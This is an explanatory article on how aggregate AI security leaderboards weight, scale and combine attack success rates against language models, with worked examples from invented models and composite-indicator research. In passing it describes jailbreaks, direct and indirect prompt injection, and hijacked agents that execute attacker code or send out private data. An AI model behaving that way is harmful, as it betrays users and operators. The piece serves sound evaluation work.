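# How weighting choices in aggregate AI security ratings change which model looks safest

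## What an aggregate AI security rating is and how it is calculated

An aggregate AI security rating is a single number that summarizes how well an AI model resists deliberate attacks. Most of the rated models are large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. Developers train these models to refuse some requests and to prioritize some instructions over others, and attackers look for inputs that defeat this training. To produce a rating, an organization runs many attacks against many models, counts how often each kind of attack works, combines the counts into one score per model, and ranks the models by score.

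Such rankings don't all measure the same thing. Sambamoorthy, Chang and Conley, at the networking company Cisco, average a model's resistance to two kinds of attack. F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* track the top-scoring models month by month. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research group FAR.AI, ranks models by what it would cost an attacker to break them reliably.

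An aggregate security rating combines a model's failure rates into one score, so that someone choosing among a dozen models doesn't have to read thirty rates for each. But a model that refuses nearly every crude request may fail in a long conversation, or when the attack is in a document that its user wants summarized. Whoever builds the score has to decide how much each of these weaknesses counts.

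### The attacks

NIST (2025), the US standards agency, sorts attacks on language models partly by who carries them out. In a direct prompting attack, the attacker is the model's user. The best-known kind is the jailbreak, in which the user tries to get around restrictions on the model's output, such as its refusal to help with a crime. In direct prompt injection, the user gives instructions that conflict with the "system prompt", the higher-trust instructions that an application's developer puts before the conversation.

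In indirect prompt injection, a third party can attack without interacting with the model, by planting instructions in something it will read later, such as a web page or an email. The victim is often an ordinary user. The attack is possible because language models take in instructions and data through the same channel.

Security matters more when the model runs an agent. An agent is a software system that prompts a model repeatedly, carries out the actions the model selects with tools such as a web browser or a code interpreter, and feeds the results back in. A hijacked agent may execute an attacker's code or send out private data, rather than just produce bad text as a jailbroken chatbot would.

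Attacks also differ in length. A single-turn attack consists of one prompt, while a multi-turn attack adapts over a conversation. From here on, "attack type" means any group of attacks that a rating scores together. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) lists hazards, the harmful outcomes an attacker might want, separately from mechanisms, the ways of achieving them. An attacker can use any mechanism to pursue any hazard. The same test results can therefore be grouped by hazard or by mechanism, and nothing in the results favors either grouping.

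### Attack success rate

The basic measurement is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. If 12 of 200 attempts work, the ASR is 6%. The resistance rate is one minus the ASR, here 94%. Some publications calculate the resistance rate first. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), for example, divides the number of scenarios in which the attack failed by the total number of scenarios, then subtracts the result from one to get the ASR. A table that includes both rates is easy to misread, because a lower ASR is safer but a higher resistance rate is safer.

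An ASR describes a model's behavior on a particular set of attacks under a particular definition of success. In *Proprietary Problems*, a Cisco report on 15 commercial models, Conley and Chang (2026) deliberately included prompts known to work well, so a high rate in some category does not mean that such harm is common in the world. They ask readers to treat each rate as valid only under the labeling rules that produced it.

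A rating can also be based on a quantity other than the ASR. Maple and colleagues put the same requests to each model in plain and jailbreak form and report the difference in the share of unsafe responses, which they call the Resilience Gap. Across eight models, that share rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, a gap of 7.57 percentage points. A model that answers many harmful requests without any jailbreak can have a small gap and still have a high ASR. Three of the eight models had negative gaps because they gave fewer unsafe responses to the jailbreak versions than to the plain ones. The better measure for a rating depends on whether its readers want to know how often a model fails under attack or how much the attack increases its failures.

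### One rating from start to finish

*How We Evaluate Model Risk* (Hofer, Fischer and Baader, 2026) describes the software-security company Snyk's method in enough detail to follow it from the first choice to the final ranking. It is a vendor's account of its own product, but it is unusually open about which parts of the method are choices.

**Choosing the attack types.** Hofer and colleagues at Snyk begin with four kinds of agent: a chatbot without tools, a coding agent with command-line access, a human-resources assistant with access to employee records, and a personal assistant that handles email, calendars and banking. They change only the model inside each agent. They then list thirty attacker goals in eight broad categories, some for attackers who talk to the agent directly and some for attackers who plant instructions in what it reads. They write that they picked the four agents pragmatically,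 from deployments that are common today, and they name web-browsing agents among the possible additions. Test data can't show whether four agents are enough, because that depends on whose use of the models the rating is for.

The attacker is a language model. It proposes an attack, receives a score and comments from a judge, and tries again from the same starting point until it succeeds or uses up its budget. Hofer and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger attacker or a bigger budget can raise the measured rates, so the choice of budget reflects an assumption about how determined real attackers are. The budget can also change rankings. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) found that changing the number and arrangement of attempts reversed the ranking of two attack methods (not models).

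**Judging the outcomes.** Where it can, Snyk uses a program to check whether the agent made the forbidden tool call or whether a secret reached the attacker's address. For goals that consist of text, such as a usable phishing message, a language model judges the result, and the team calibrates it against human-labeled examples. The choice of judge can greatly change the measured ASR. In experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, one family of attacks had a mean ASR of 96.0% when the judge matched keywords and 2.7% when a language model graded the answers. Human labels can show which judge makes more mistakes, but only after someone has defined success.

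**Computing a rate per type.** This step is mostly arithmetic. Snyk, for example, runs several tasks for each attacker goal and calculates the share that succeed. But pooling attempts of different types gives more weight to the type with more attempts. Conley and Chang ran 30,090 single-turn prompts and 6,986 multi-turn attacks, and they report the two rates separately. If they had pooled the attempts, single-turn attacks would have had 81% of the weight.

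Normalization puts measurements on a common scale before they are combined. Snyk multiplies each attack success rate (ASR) by 2.5 and caps the result at 1, so every ASR of 40% or more counts as complete failure. An ASR of 10% becomes 0.25 and one of 20% becomes 0.5, while 45% and 90% both become 1. An attacker who can retry needs only one success, so a rise from 10% to 20% should worry a defender more than a rise from 90% to 100%. This is a decent argument for having some cap, but not for setting it at 40% in particular.

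**Weighting.** Each goal then gets an impact score from 0 to 9. The team uses a rating method from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes software-security guidance, to assess the technical and the business damage, takes the worse of the two, and then the highest value across the four agents. The risk score for a goal, rounded up to a whole number, is

$$\text{risk} = 1000 \times \min(2.5 \times \text{ASR},\ 1) \times \frac{\text{impact}}{9}.$$

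If attackers achieve a goal of impact 9 in one attempt out of ten, the score is 250. If they achieve a goal of impact 2 in every attempt, the score is 223. Lower scores are better, so the model looks safer on the goal where it always fails. That may well be right, if the impact scores are right. Hofer and colleagues acknowledge that a low score can mean either that the model resisted or that the goal had little impact.

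Snyk combines the goal scores into subcategory scores, the subcategory scores into scores for the eight categories, and those into one overall score. At each step it takes the root mean square, which is the square root of the average of the squared scores. The result lies between the ordinary average and the maximum, so it leans toward the higher, worse scores. For example, one model scored 228, 217 and 145 on the three goals under bias, which gives a root mean square of 200 and an ordinary average of 197.

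A goal's weight also depends on how the tree groups it with other goals. Insecure code generation is the only goal in its category, so it gets one eighth of the weight in the final average of squares. Gender bias gets one seventy-second, because it shares its subcategory with two other goals and its category with two other subcategories. The team's grouping therefore makes insecure code generation count nine times as much as gender bias, before any difference in impact is considered.

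The last step is to sort the models by overall score, where lower is safer. In the August 16, 2026 snapshot of five OpenAI models, GPT 5.6 Terra came first with 83, followed by GPT 5.5 with 92, GPT 5.2 with 136, GPT 5 with 221 and GPT-OSS 120B with 316. GPT 5.2 ranked third overall but was the worst of the five on gender bias. GPT 5.6 Terra's overall score is lower than its score in any of the four agent settings (91 to 152) because the overall score is calculated from the tree of goals, not from those settings. Hofer and colleagues list error estimates as future work, so it is hard to say whether the difference between 83 and 92 is real.

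Cisco's leaderboard uses a much simpler calculation, with no impact scores and no cap. Sambamoorthy and colleagues average the single-turn and multi-turn resistance rates, weighting each at 50%. They label the results on a scale from "Excellent" (85% and above) to "Poor" (below 50%). The two attack types, the even weighting and the cut-offs are still design choices.

### Composite indicators

An aggregate AI security rating is what statisticians call a composite indicator, a single number made by scaling, weighting and combining several measurements. The standard manual is the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), prepared by the OECD with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. It covers indices that rank countries on things like competitiveness or innovation, but each of its ten steps has a fairly direct counterpart in an AI security rating.

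| Handbook step | Counterpart in an AI security rating |
|---|---|
| 1. Theoretical framework | Define "secure": against whom, and for which uses |
| 2. Data selection | Choose attack types and test sets |
| 3. Imputation of missing data | Decide what to do when a model has no result for a type |
| 4. Multivariate analysis | Check which attack types rise and fall together across models |
| 5. Normalization | Put the ASRs on a common scale |
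| 6. Weighting and aggregation | Set the weights and the rule for combining |
| 7. Uncertainty and sensitivity analysis | Redo the ranking under other choices |
| 8. Back to the data | Trace a score to the attack types behind it |
| 9. Links to other indicators | Compare the score with other measures, such as general capability |
| 10. Visualization | Publish the table, chart or grade |

Country indices raise the same problem because countries, like models, are good at different things. The handbook's running example is the United Nations' Technology Achievement Index, which combines eight indicators. When the eight are simply averaged on a scale from 0 to 100, Finland scores 74 and Japan 70. Japan scores 100 for patents to Finland's 19, while Finland scores 100 for university enrollment in science and engineering to Japan's 36. Finland's lead therefore depends on an implied judgment about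 how much enrollment makes up for how many patents, and that judgment can't be derived from the two countries' statistics.

Some specialists conclude that one should publish only the separate indicators, without combining them. According to a summary quoted in the handbook, their main objection is that index builders set weights arbitrarily, while the other camp replies that a single summary score can be meaningful and gets policymakers' attention. The handbook doesn't try to settle the dispute, but it calls weights "essentially value judgements", whatever method produces them, and warns that an opaquely constructed index can hide serious failings in some dimensions.

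The problem is harder to see in AI security ratings because attack success rates (ASRs) are all percentages, so they look ready to add. Anyone adding patents per head to years of schooling would notice that the units differ.

### Two invented models

A small example with made-up numbers shows the calculation with everything else removed. Write $p_i$ for a model's ASR on attack type $i$ and $w_i$ for the weight of that type, with the weights summing to 1. The simplest aggregate is the weighted average

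$$S = \sum_i w_i\, p_i,$$

and a lower $S$ means a safer model. There are two attack types and two models.

| | ASR on type 1 | ASR on type 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1% | 49% |
| Model B | 20% | 32% |

Model A fails 1% of the time against the first type and 49% of the time against the second, while model B fails 20% and 32% of the time. With equal weights, $w_1 = w_2 = 0.5$, model A scores $0.5 \times 1\% + 0.5 \times 49\% = 25\%$, and model B scores $0.5 \times 20\% + 0.5 \times 32\% = 26\%$. Model A therefore looks safer by one percentage point.

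## Theory: how scales and weights set the exchange rate between attack types

Model A's one-point lead depends on the equal weights. If the rating's builder gives type 1 a quarter of the weight and type 2 three quarters, model A scores $0.25 \times 1\% + 0.75 \times 49\% = 37\%$ and model B scores $0.25 \times 20\% + 0.75 \times 32\% = 29\%$, so model B looks safer by eight points.

In a weighted average, the ratio of two weights is the exchange rate between their attack types. If a model's ASR on type 1 rises by one percentage point, its score $S$ rises by $w_1$ points, and its ASR on type 2 has to fall by $w_1/w_2$ points to bring $S$ back to where it was.

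With equal weights, one point on type 1 offsets one point on type 2. Model A is 19 points better than model B on type 1 and 17 points worse on type 2, so it gets the better overall rating. With weights of 25/75, a point on type 1 counts only a third as much as a point on type 2. Model A's 19-point advantage then offsets only 6.3 of the 17 points, so model B gets the better rating.

The exchange rate is also the same everywhere on the scale. Going from 2% to 1% on type 1 improves a model's rating by the same amount as going from 90% to 89%. Snyk's cap at 40% breaks this pattern, and geometric and worst-case rules break it in other ways.

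### Why a weight is not a measure of importance

People who set weights usually have something else in mind. They ask which attack types matter most and give those the biggest numbers. Munda and Nardo (2005), in *Constructing Consistent Composite Indicators*, argue that this is a mistake whenever the index is a weighted sum. For any index $I(x_1, \dots, x_n)$, the amount of component $r$ that makes up for losing one unit of component $j$ is approximately

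$$\frac{\partial I/\partial x_j}{\partial I/\partial x_r},$$

and for a weighted sum this is just $w_j/w_r$. Importance, on their account, belongs to the thing itself, whatever units anyone measures it in. An exchange rate depends on the units.

Their example is a sustainability index that includes GDP and the percentage of species under protection. Suppose someone judges that 100 million euros of extra GDP makes up for a drop of one percentage point in protected species. If GDP is measured in euros, the weight on species has to be 100 million times the weight on GDP. If the index uses GDP per head instead, and the same judgment comes to 100 euros per head, the weight on species has to be only 100 times the weight on GDP. The weight on GDP relative to species therefore has to be a million times larger to express the same judgment.

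Rescaling the figures doesn't remove the need for different weights. If the builder divides every figure by the leading country's, 100 million euros becomes 0.1% of the leader's GDP, while 100 euros per head becomes about 0.31% of the leader's GDP per head.

Attack success rates (ASRs) have the same problem, because a percentage point can mean different things. Suppose a rating counts single tries, then switches one attack type to counting whether any of ten tries succeeds. If the tries are independent, an ASR of 1% becomes 9.6% and an ASR of 2% becomes 18.3%. The gap between two strong models grows from one point to almost nine, so that attack type affects the rating far more than before unless the builder cuts its weight.

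The OECD handbook also treats weights in a sum as trade-offs, and it recommends other ways of combining the components for anyone who wants weights to represent importance. Munda and Nardo add that the only consistent way to set weights for a sum is to ask which pairs of results someone would regard as equally good. They admit that this is much harder than assigning importance scores, but a buyer can at least try. Someone choosing a model to read a company's email can consider whether being 20 points better against crude jailbreaks would make up for being 10 points worse against indirect prompt injection. Deciding how important indirect prompt injection is wouldn't tell them how many points to trade for it.

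### The crossover weight

For two models and two attack types, it is easy to find the exact weight at which the order changes. Let $w$ be the weight on type 1, so that type 2 gets $1-w$, and write $a_1, a_2$ for model A's ASRs and $b_1, b_2$ for model B's. The two scores are equal when model A's advantage on type 1 exactly pays for its disadvantage on type 2:

$$w\,(b_1 - a_1) = (1-w)\,(a_2 - b_2).$$

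Solving for $w$ gives the crossover weight,

$$w^* = \frac{a_2 - b_2}{(a_2 - b_2) + (b_1 - a_1)} = \frac{17}{17 + 19} = \frac{17}{36} \approx 0.47.$$

Model A leads when type 1 has more than 47% of the weight, and model B leads when type 1 has less. At 47%, both models score about 26.3%.

The crossover depends only on the differences between the models' rates. Adding 30 points to all four rates would make both models much less safe but leave the crossover at 17/36. The gap between the scores is $36w - 17$ points in model A's favor, so changing $w$ by 0.01 changes the gap by 0.36 points. Equal weighting is less than 0.03 above the crossover, and it would be hard to defend a weight of 0.50 to someone who preferred 0.45, which puts model B ahead. If the crossover were 0.05, model A would lead under almost any weights anyone would seriously propose.

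On a leaderboard with two attack types, each pair of models ties at no more than one weight, unless their rates are identical, and the published order can change only at these crossover weights. Twelve models make 66 pairs, so checking them all takes little computation. With more attack types, a pair can tie at many combinations of weights, which for three types form a line across the triangle of possible weights. For any number of types, two models tie when the weighted differences between them sum to zero.

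### Dominance

Some pairs have no crossover. Suppose model X has an ASR no higher than model Y's on every attack type, and a lower one on at least one type. Then X dominates Y, and the difference between their scores is

$$S_Y - S_X = \sum_i w_i\,(y_i - x_i).$$

No term in this sum is negative, and if all the weights are positive, at least one term is above zero. So $S_Y$ is greater than $S_X$ for any choice of positive weights, and Y can't rank ahead of X. If the builder sets some weights to zero, the two may tie, but Y still can't rank ahead.

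If neither of two models dominates the other and their scores aren't identical, each is better on at least one attack type, and putting nearly all the weight on that type puts it ahead. Conley and Chang found that single-turn and multi-turn attacks put their 15 models in different orders. So at least one pair of models changes places between the two lists, and which of the two looks safer depends on the weights.

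A model can be unable to rank first under any weighted average of raw ASRs, even if no other model dominates it. For example, a model with ASRs of 15% on type 1 and 40% on type 2 beats model B on type 1 and model A on type 2. But model A scores better whenever type 1 has more than 39% of the weight, and model B scores better whenever type 1 has less than 62%, so at least one of them is always ahead. A buyer who tolerates at most 15% on type 1, and then wants the lowest available rate on type 2, would still pick this model.

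### Common scales

Builders often normalize attack success rates (ASRs) before weighting them. The handbook lists nine normalization methods. Four of these, along with leaving the rates unchanged, are the natural candidates for ASRs. In the table below, $\min_i$, $\max_i$, $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the minimum, maximum, mean and standard deviation of all rated models' ASRs on attack type $i$. $R_i = \max_i - \min_i$ is the range, and $r_i$ is the ASR of a chosen reference model.

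| Method | Scaled value | Worth of one point on type 1, in points on type 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw rate | $p_i$ | $w_1/w_2$ |
| Min-max | $(p_i - \min_i)/R_i$ | $(w_1/w_2) \times (R_2/R_1)$ |
| Z-score | $(p_i - \mu_i)/\sigma_i$ | $(w_1/w_2) \times (\sigma_2/\sigma_1)$ |
| Distance from a reference model | $p_i/r_i$ | $(w_1/w_2) \times (r_2/r_1)$ |
| Rank | position of $p_i$ among the models | no fixed rate |

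The weights alone set the exchange rate between attack types only when the rating uses raw rates. Min-max scaling, which stretches each component to run from 0 to 1, divides each weight by that component's range. The range depends on which models are in the table, so a third model can change the exchange rate used to compare the other two.

With only models A and B in the table, min-max scaling gives model A scores of 0 and 1 and model B scores of 1 and 0. Equal weights then produce a tie, as they would for any two models that each beat the other on one attack type. Adding a third model with ASRs of 60% and 50%, worse than both A and B on each type, widens the type 1 range from 19 to 59 points but the type 2 range only from 17 to 18. One point on type 1 now counts as much as 18/59, or 0.31, of a point on type 2. Model B wins with the lower score, 0.16 against model A's 0.47.

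Replacing that hopeless model with another, at 21% on type 1 and 90% on type 2, changes the ranges to 20 and 58 points. A point on type 1 is then worth 2.9 points on type 2, and model A wins with 0.15 against model B's 0.47. Each added model determines whether A or B wins, even though nobody would buy it. Z-scores have a slightly milder form of the same weakness. With the 60%/50% model in the table, they give an exchange rate of 0.34, where scaling by range gives 0.31.

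The handbook warns that outliers can distort min-max scores, and that the method gives more influence to components on which scores differ little. If all models have ASRs between 2% and 4% on some attack type, that two-point range counts as much as a range from 10% to 90% on another. A builder can keep a model's score from depending on the other models by fixing the limits in advance. For ASRs the obvious limits are 0% and 100%, which leave the raw rates unchanged.

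Dividing by a reference model's rates creates a different problem, because the result depends on whether the builder counts failures or successes. With model A as the reference and equal weights, model A scores 1 on ASR and model B scores 10.3, so model A looks far safer. On resistance rate, where higher is safer, model A again scores 1 but model B scores 1.07, so model B looks safer. The handbook shows the same effect with a small index of temperature and humidity, in which a country's score rises from one year to the next if temperature is measured in Celsius but falls if it is measured in Fahrenheit. Min-max scaling and z-scores don't have this problem.

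Ranks ignore the size of the gaps between scores, but they too depend on which models are in the table. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Beyond Arrow* using HELM MMLU, a test suite that records accuracy, running time and output length for language models on 57 school and university subjects. For world history, they ranked 15 models by their average rank on the three measures, then added a sixteenth, Llama-2. It was less accurate than all the others, but its running time fell between those of Claude-3-Opus and GPT-3.5. Claude-3-Opus dropped from third place to fifth, falling behind GPT-3.5. They found such reversals in 44 of the 57 subjects.

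All this makes a fairly good case for not normalizing ASRs. The handbook says that indicators already expressed in the same standard sometimes need no normalization. Its example is an index built entirely from percentages of businesses that use some technology, where rescaling would lose the meaning of the percentages. Using raw rates is still a judgment that a percentage point matters equally on every attack type, unless the weights differ. But readers can see that judgment in the weights, and it doesn't change when someone adds a model.

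### Nominal and effective weights

An attack type's nominal weight is its weight in the rating's formula. Its effective weight is its influence on the final scores, which also depends on how the rated models differ from one another.

*Ratings and rankings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2011) explains the difference with an imaginary university dean who scores professors on publications, teaching and administrative work, weighting each equally. Suppose the three scores are uncorrelated, but publications have a variance of 7 and the others each have a variance of 1. The squared correlation with the final score is then 0.778 for publications and 0.016 for each of the others. By that measure, publications matter 49 times as much as teaching, despite the equal weights.

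The dean can fix this by standardizing the three measures, but correlation then causes a similar problem. If teaching and administration correlate at 0.7 with each other and not at all with publications, the squared correlation with the final score is 0.657 for each of them and 0.227 for publications. Teaching then arguably counts almost three times as much as publications.

Two measures of influence are in common use. An older one, from research on educational tests, is what gave the effective weight its name:

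$$\varepsilon_i = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(S,\, w_i p_i)}{\operatorname{Var}(S)}.$$

These sum to 1 across the components, which makes them easy to compare with nominal weights, but they can be negative. Paruolo and colleagues prefer the "main effect",

$$\eta_i^2 = \frac{\operatorname{Var}\big(\operatorname{E}[S \mid p_i]\big)}{\operatorname{Var}(S)},$$

which is the share of the variance in scores that would disappear, on average, if one could hold component $i$ fixed. It is never negative and it picks up curved relationships, but when components are correlated the main effects can sum to more than 1.

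Suppose the models' ASRs have a standard deviation of 5 points on type 1 and 20 points on type 2, with no correlation between them. With equal nominal weights, the effective weights are $25/425$ and $400/425$, or about 6% and 94%. The aggregate ranking is therefore nearly the same as the ranking on type 2.

This may not need correcting. The exchange rate is still one for one, as the formula implies. Type 1 has little influence because the models hardly differ on it, and a buyer has little reason to choose among them on that basis. Standardizing would equalize the influence by making each point on type 1 worth four points on type 2, but some of the small differences it magnifies may be noise. The composite-indicator literature tends to treat a gap between nominal and effective weights as a defect, which makes sense for patents and schooling, where the units are arbitrary. For ASRs, it is better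 to treat the gap as information. A reader who sees "50% single-turn" in a rating's description should know if single-turn results barely affect the order.

Correlation is harder to deal with than variance. The 2009 Human Development Index, the United Nations' ranking of countries by health, education and income, put 11% of its weight on school enrollment and 33% on GDP per head, yet Paruolo and colleagues estimate nearly equal main effects for the two, 0.81 and 0.84. All four of the index's components rise and fall together, so they rank countries similarly and the weights are "little more than cosmetic". The Sustainable Society Index had the opposite problem, in that equal weights gave unequal influence. Two of its five components each had a weight of 2/7, but some components were negatively correlated. Fixing one of the two would have removed about two thirds of the variance in scores,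 and fixing the other only 9%.

Becker, Saisana and colleagues (2017), in *Weights and importance in composite indicators*, split each component's influence on the final score into a part it shares with the other components and a part of its own. They find the component's own part by predicting the component from all the others and measuring how strongly the final score depends on what the prediction misses. If a component has almost no influence of its own, changing its weight will do little.

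Researchers tried to find weights that would give each component of the Resource Governance Index its intended influence. The index rates how openly 58 countries run their oil, gas and mining industries. It gives reporting practices a weight of 0.40 and three other components 0.20 each. But the actual influence of reporting practices was 0.30, barely more than the 0.28 of safeguards and quality controls, one of the other three. To get the intended two-to-one ratio, the index would need a weight of 1.30 on reporting and minus 0.46 on safeguards. In a security rating, a negative weight would raise a model's score when it did worse on that component.

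In the Water Retention Index, by contrast, the five components were only weakly correlated. Becker and colleagues used positive weights to bring their influences, which had ranged from 0.10 to 0.31, to exactly 0.20 each. So a builder can usually correct for unequal spread, but strong correlation may make the intended influence impossible to achieve. Paruolo and colleagues reached a similar conclusion, finding that four of the five weighted-average indices they tried to correct would have needed negative weights to match the stated importance.

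### Counting one weakness twice

Correlated attack types can also cause double counting. According to the handbook, if two attack types measure the same weakness and have weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, that weakness really has a weight of $w_1 + w_2$. Suppose the rating in the example adds a third attack type that works by the same mechanism as type 2, so every model has the same ASR on types 2 and 3. With equal weights on all three types, model A scores 33% and model B scores 28%. Model B now looks safer than model A, although the third type added no information.

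Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, found this in a capability ranking, the Open LLM Leaderboard, which averaged six tests. Two of the six, called BBH and MMLU-Pro, had a correlation of 0.96 across 4,576 models, but each counted separately. Sha and Zhao estimate how many independent things a set of tests measures with

$$\text{ED} = \frac{1}{\sum_k \lambda_k^2},$$

where $\lambda_k$ is the share of the variation among models that lies along the $k$-th independent direction. Six equally large, unrelated directions would give 6, and a single shared direction would give 1. The leaderboard's six tests gave 1.7. Under random weights, the model in first place changed 38% of the time.

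A high correlation doesn't prove double counting, however. The handbook mentions two measures of European businesses in 2003, internet use and having a website, with a correlation of 0.88. One could reasonably count them as one thing or two. In AI security, resistance to jailbreaks and resistance to prompt injection might be correlated because careful developers work on both. An attacker could still use either, and fixing one weakness might not fix the other. In that case, each deserves its own weight. Counting two attack types separately is much harder to justify if they exploit the same flaw and a single fix would stop both.

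Correlations also depend on which models are in the sample. Two other tests on the same leaderboard, MATH and MuSR, had a correlation of about 0.5 across all the models and $-0.64$ within a selected group of 188. The correlations between tests, and therefore their effective weights, could be quite different in a rating of twenty leading models than in a rating of two hundred assorted ones.

### Equal weights and pooled attempts

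According to the handbook, equal weighting doesn't mean "no weights", though builders often choose it because it seems to avoid a judgment. *On the Methodological Framework of Composite Indices* (Greco, Ishizaka and colleagues, 2018) reviews the usual justifications, such as simplicity, disagreement among decision makers and supposed objectivity, and cites critics who consider equal weighting just as subjective as any other scheme.

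Equal weighting still depends on a judgment about which components to list. If a builder splits type 2 into three subtypes, say by the format of the document that carries the attack, and weights all four types equally, type 2 gets three times the weight of type 1. If the models' rates on the three subtypes match their old rate on type 2, this is the same 25/75 weighting that put model B first, 29% against 37%. Splitting type 1 instead gives 75/25, and model A ranks first, 13% against 23%. Both lists are equally weighted, and a builder could defend either as a sensible way to sort attacks.

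*Nation-based peer assessment of Europe's Sustainable Development Goal performance* weights its 166 indicators equally, partly to avoid subjective bias. The environment gets 34% of the weight because 57 of the indicators concern it, not because anyone judged that it matters that much. Weighting the groups equally instead gives indicators in smaller groups more weight, as in Snyk's tree of goals. Greco and colleagues give the example of an Italian well-being data set with 134 indicators in 12 groups of unequal size, where equal weights for the groups mean unequal weights for the indicators, and vice versa.

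Including a baseline in an average is also a weighting decision. Nguyen and colleagues averaged the success rates of eight jailbreak methods, as judged by keyword matching, and got 68.3%. When they included the unmodified requests as a ninth row, the average fell to 62.1%. That row received one ninth of the weight, although it didn't measure resistance to attack.

Pooling hides the weights most thoroughly. If a builder puts all attempts together and reports a single success rate, the result is

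$$\frac{\sum_i n_i\, p_i}{\sum_i n_i},$$

where $n_i$ is the number of attempts of type $i$. This is a weighted average with $w_i = n_i / \sum_j n_j$, so each type's weight is its share of the attempts. Researchers who evaluate classifiers call this micro-averaging, and they call the alternative, in which every class counts equally, macro-averaging. *Inference-Layer Security (2026)*, which covers software for recognizing attacks on AI systems, reports both, because micro-averaging lets the most common class dominate and rare attacks almost disappear.

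The number of attempts for each attack type usually depends more on the effort they take than on the danger they pose. Single-turn prompts are easy to write and run, so test sets contain a lot of them. Their 81% share of the attempts in Cisco's tests also depends on what counts as an attempt. Sambamoorthy and colleagues describe the 6,986 multi-turn attacks as spread over 1,456 conversations. Counting conversations instead of attacks would give single-turn prompts 95% of the weight.

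## Theory: when strength against one attack may offset weakness against another

A weighted average can give a middling score to a model that fails against every attack of one type. If a model blocks every type 1 attack and no type 2 attacks, its average attack success rate (ASR) with equal weights is 50%, the same as for a model that blocks half of each. Compensability is the degree to which a good result on one component can offset a bad result on another. A weighted average allows complete compensability, because a one-point improvement on one component always offsets a fixed number of points lost on another, however bad the results get.

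The OECD handbook illustrates this with two imaginary countries. One scores 21, 1, 1 and 1 on four indicators and the other scores 6 on all four, so both average 6. Their geometric means, each the fourth root of the product of the four scores, are 2.14 and 6. The handbook treats the geometric mean as a compromise because a high score still makes up for low ones, but not at a fixed rate. Greco and colleagues cite a strict definition under which a rule is non-compensatory only if it allows no trade-offs.

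### From the average to the worst case

A model's resistance rate on attack type $i$ is $q_i = 1 - p_i$. Model A resists 99% of type 1 attacks and 51% of type 2 attacks, while model B resists 80% and 68%. The scores below use equal weights.

| Rule | Formula | Model A | Model B | Looks safer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean of resistance rates | $\sum_i w_i q_i$ | 75.0 | 74.0 | A |
| Geometric mean of resistance rates | $\prod_i q_i^{w_i}$ | 71.1 | 73.8 | B |
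| Harmonic mean of resistance rates | $1 / \sum_i (w_i/q_i)$ | 67.3 | 73.5 | B |
| Worst case | $\min_i q_i$ | 51 | 68 | B |
| Geometric mean of ASRs (lower is safer) | $\prod_i p_i^{w_i}$ | 7.0 | 25.3 | A |

The four rules for resistance rates are all cases of the power mean,

$$M_\rho = \Big(\sum_i w_i\, q_i^{\rho}\Big)^{1/\rho}.$$

Setting $\rho = 1$ gives the arithmetic mean and $\rho = -1$ the harmonic mean. The geometric mean is the limit as $\rho$ approaches 0, and the worst case is the limit as $\rho$ goes to minus infinity. Economists describe the same range with the elasticity of substitution, $1/(1-\rho)$. In *Measuring Wellbeing*, Klugman and Kovacevic (2011) give it as infinite for the arithmetic mean, 1 for the geometric mean and 0 for the worst case.

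Models A and B tie at a $\rho$ of about 0.73, which is much closer to the arithmetic mean than to the geometric mean. So a builder who reduces compensability only slightly will rank model B first.

For any power mean, one point of resistance on type 2 is worth

$$\frac{w_2}{w_1}\left(\frac{q_1}{q_2}\right)^{1-\rho}$$

points on type 1. For model A with equal weights, that is 1 point under the arithmetic mean, 1.9 under the geometric and 3.8 under the harmonic. For model B, whose two rates are closer together, the geometric mean gives only 1.2. The developer of an uneven model therefore gains most by working on its weakest type. In the handbook's example, adding one unit to the uneven country's second indicator raises its geometric mean by 19%, while the same unit gives the even country 4%.

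The weights still matter under these rules. The two models tie when type 1 has 57% of the weight under the geometric mean, compared with 47% under the arithmetic mean. Between those two weights, the choice of mean determines which model looks safer.

Snyk's root mean square also has low compensability, because the worst scores affect it most. Applied to the raw ASRs with equal weights, it gives model A 34.7 and model B 26.7, so model B looks safer.

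### Averaging failures instead of successes

With an arithmetic mean, averaging ASRs is equivalent to averaging resistance rates, since an average ASR of 25% means an average resistance rate of 75%. With a geometric mean, the choice matters, and model A is far ahead in the last row of the table.

A geometric mean falls toward zero when any one of its components does. Zero resistance means total failure, so a geometric mean of resistance rates is poor if the model is very weak against even one attack type. An ASR of zero means perfect security, so averaging ASRs instead can give a model an excellent score for being very strong against one type. The ranking depends on the ratios between the models' rates. On type 1, model B's ASR is 20 times model A's, while on type 2, model A's is only 1.5 times model B's. In the extreme case, a model with ASRs of 0% and 100% scores zero on both scales, which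 is the best possible result for ASRs and the worst possible for resistance rates.

Zeros also cause practical problems. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) uses geometric means in several indices, and its technical notes, which include *Technical note 1. Calculating the Human Development Index*, explain how it handles zeros. In its Gender Inequality Index, UNDP counts a parliament with no women as 0.1% female, because a zero would make the mean zero regardless of the other components. A builder averaging ASRs geometrically would need a similar substitute whenever no attack succeeds. If model A's ASR on type 1 were zero, substituting 0.1% would give it a score of 2.2, and substituting 0.01% would give it 0.7.

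The geometric mean does solve one of the scaling problems. Klugman and Kovacevic point out that multiplying a component by a constant never changes the ranking. Dividing every rate by a reference model's rate therefore has no effect on the order. But moving the zero point does affect it. Min-max scaling of resistance rates would put the worst model on each attack type at zero, so any model that came last on even one type would score zero overall.

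### Which attacker each rule describes

With equal weights, the arithmetic mean of the ASRs is the success rate of an attacker who makes one attempt and picks the attack type by coin toss. This attacker succeeds 25% of the time against model A and 26% against model B. More realistically, the weights can represent the mix of attacks that a company expects from many people, and the weighted average is then the share of those attacks that succeeds.

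A determined attacker would try something else after a failure. If one tries every type once, needs only one success, and the outcomes are independent, the chance of success is

$$1 - \prod_i (1 - p_i),$$

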